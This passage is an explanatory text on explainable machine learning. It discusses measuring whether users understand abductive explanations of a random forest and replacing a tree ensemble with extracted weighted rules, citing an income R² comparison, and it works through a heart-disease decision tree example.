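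Running times and feature counts don't measure whether people understand an explanation. Chagas and colleagues, for instance, worry that ordinary AXps could make users overconfident, but they measured the model's confidence, not the users'. A direct test would show people an explanation for one patient and ask them to predict the forest's output for others, including patients who don't match the explanation. A reader of Q's AXp {x1, x3} may correctly predict Yes for everyone who matches it but wrongly assume that everyone else gets No.

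### Replacing the forest

If a forest is too complicated to explain briefly, we could use a simpler model instead. Liu and colleagues extract a small set of rules from a large tree ensemble. Each rule is a full or shortened path through a tree and has a weight. The new model predicts by adding up the weights of the rules that apply. An optimization program chooses the rules, their lengths and their weights together, so that the new model predicts as well as possible for its size.

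They tried this on survey data about household income, using R², the share of the variation in income that a model accounts for on new data:

| Model | Number of rules | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Single decision tree | 4 | 0.28 |
| Rules extracted from the ensemble | 10 | 0.50 |
| Boosted ensemble of 500 trees | 32,000 | 0.55 |

Liu and colleagues thus kept most of the ensemble's accuracy with ten rules that a person can read in a minute. This result comes from one data set, and the model predicts an amount rather than a class, so a forest that diagnoses patients might lose more accuracy. A researcher looking for patterns in income may accept some loss, but a hospital may not want to miss more cases of heart disease to get a shorter explanation.

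A lender that replaces the ensemble with the ten rules can explain each decision by citing the rules used to make it. If the lender keeps using the ensemble and only shows applicants the rules, the explanation will be wrong wherever the two give different results.

The heart-disease forest can be replaced without any loss. A single tree gives the same answer for every patient:

1. If there is no chest pain, output No.
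2. Otherwise, if the arteries are blocked, output Yes.
3. Otherwise, if circulation is good, output No.
4. Otherwise, output Yes if weight is above 75, and No if it isn't.

P's path through this tree is chest pain and blocked arteries, which is also P's AXp. But Marques-Silva warns that even models considered interpretable can give arbitrarily redundant explanations. Suppose a patient has chest pain, clear arteries, poor circulation and a weight of 80. The path to Yes has four conditions, including clear arteries, so a reader might conclude that clear arteries contributed to a diagnosis of heart disease. The patient's only AXp is chest pain, poor circulation and a weight above 75. So we would still want to compute AXps even for this simpler model, which is easy for a single tree.
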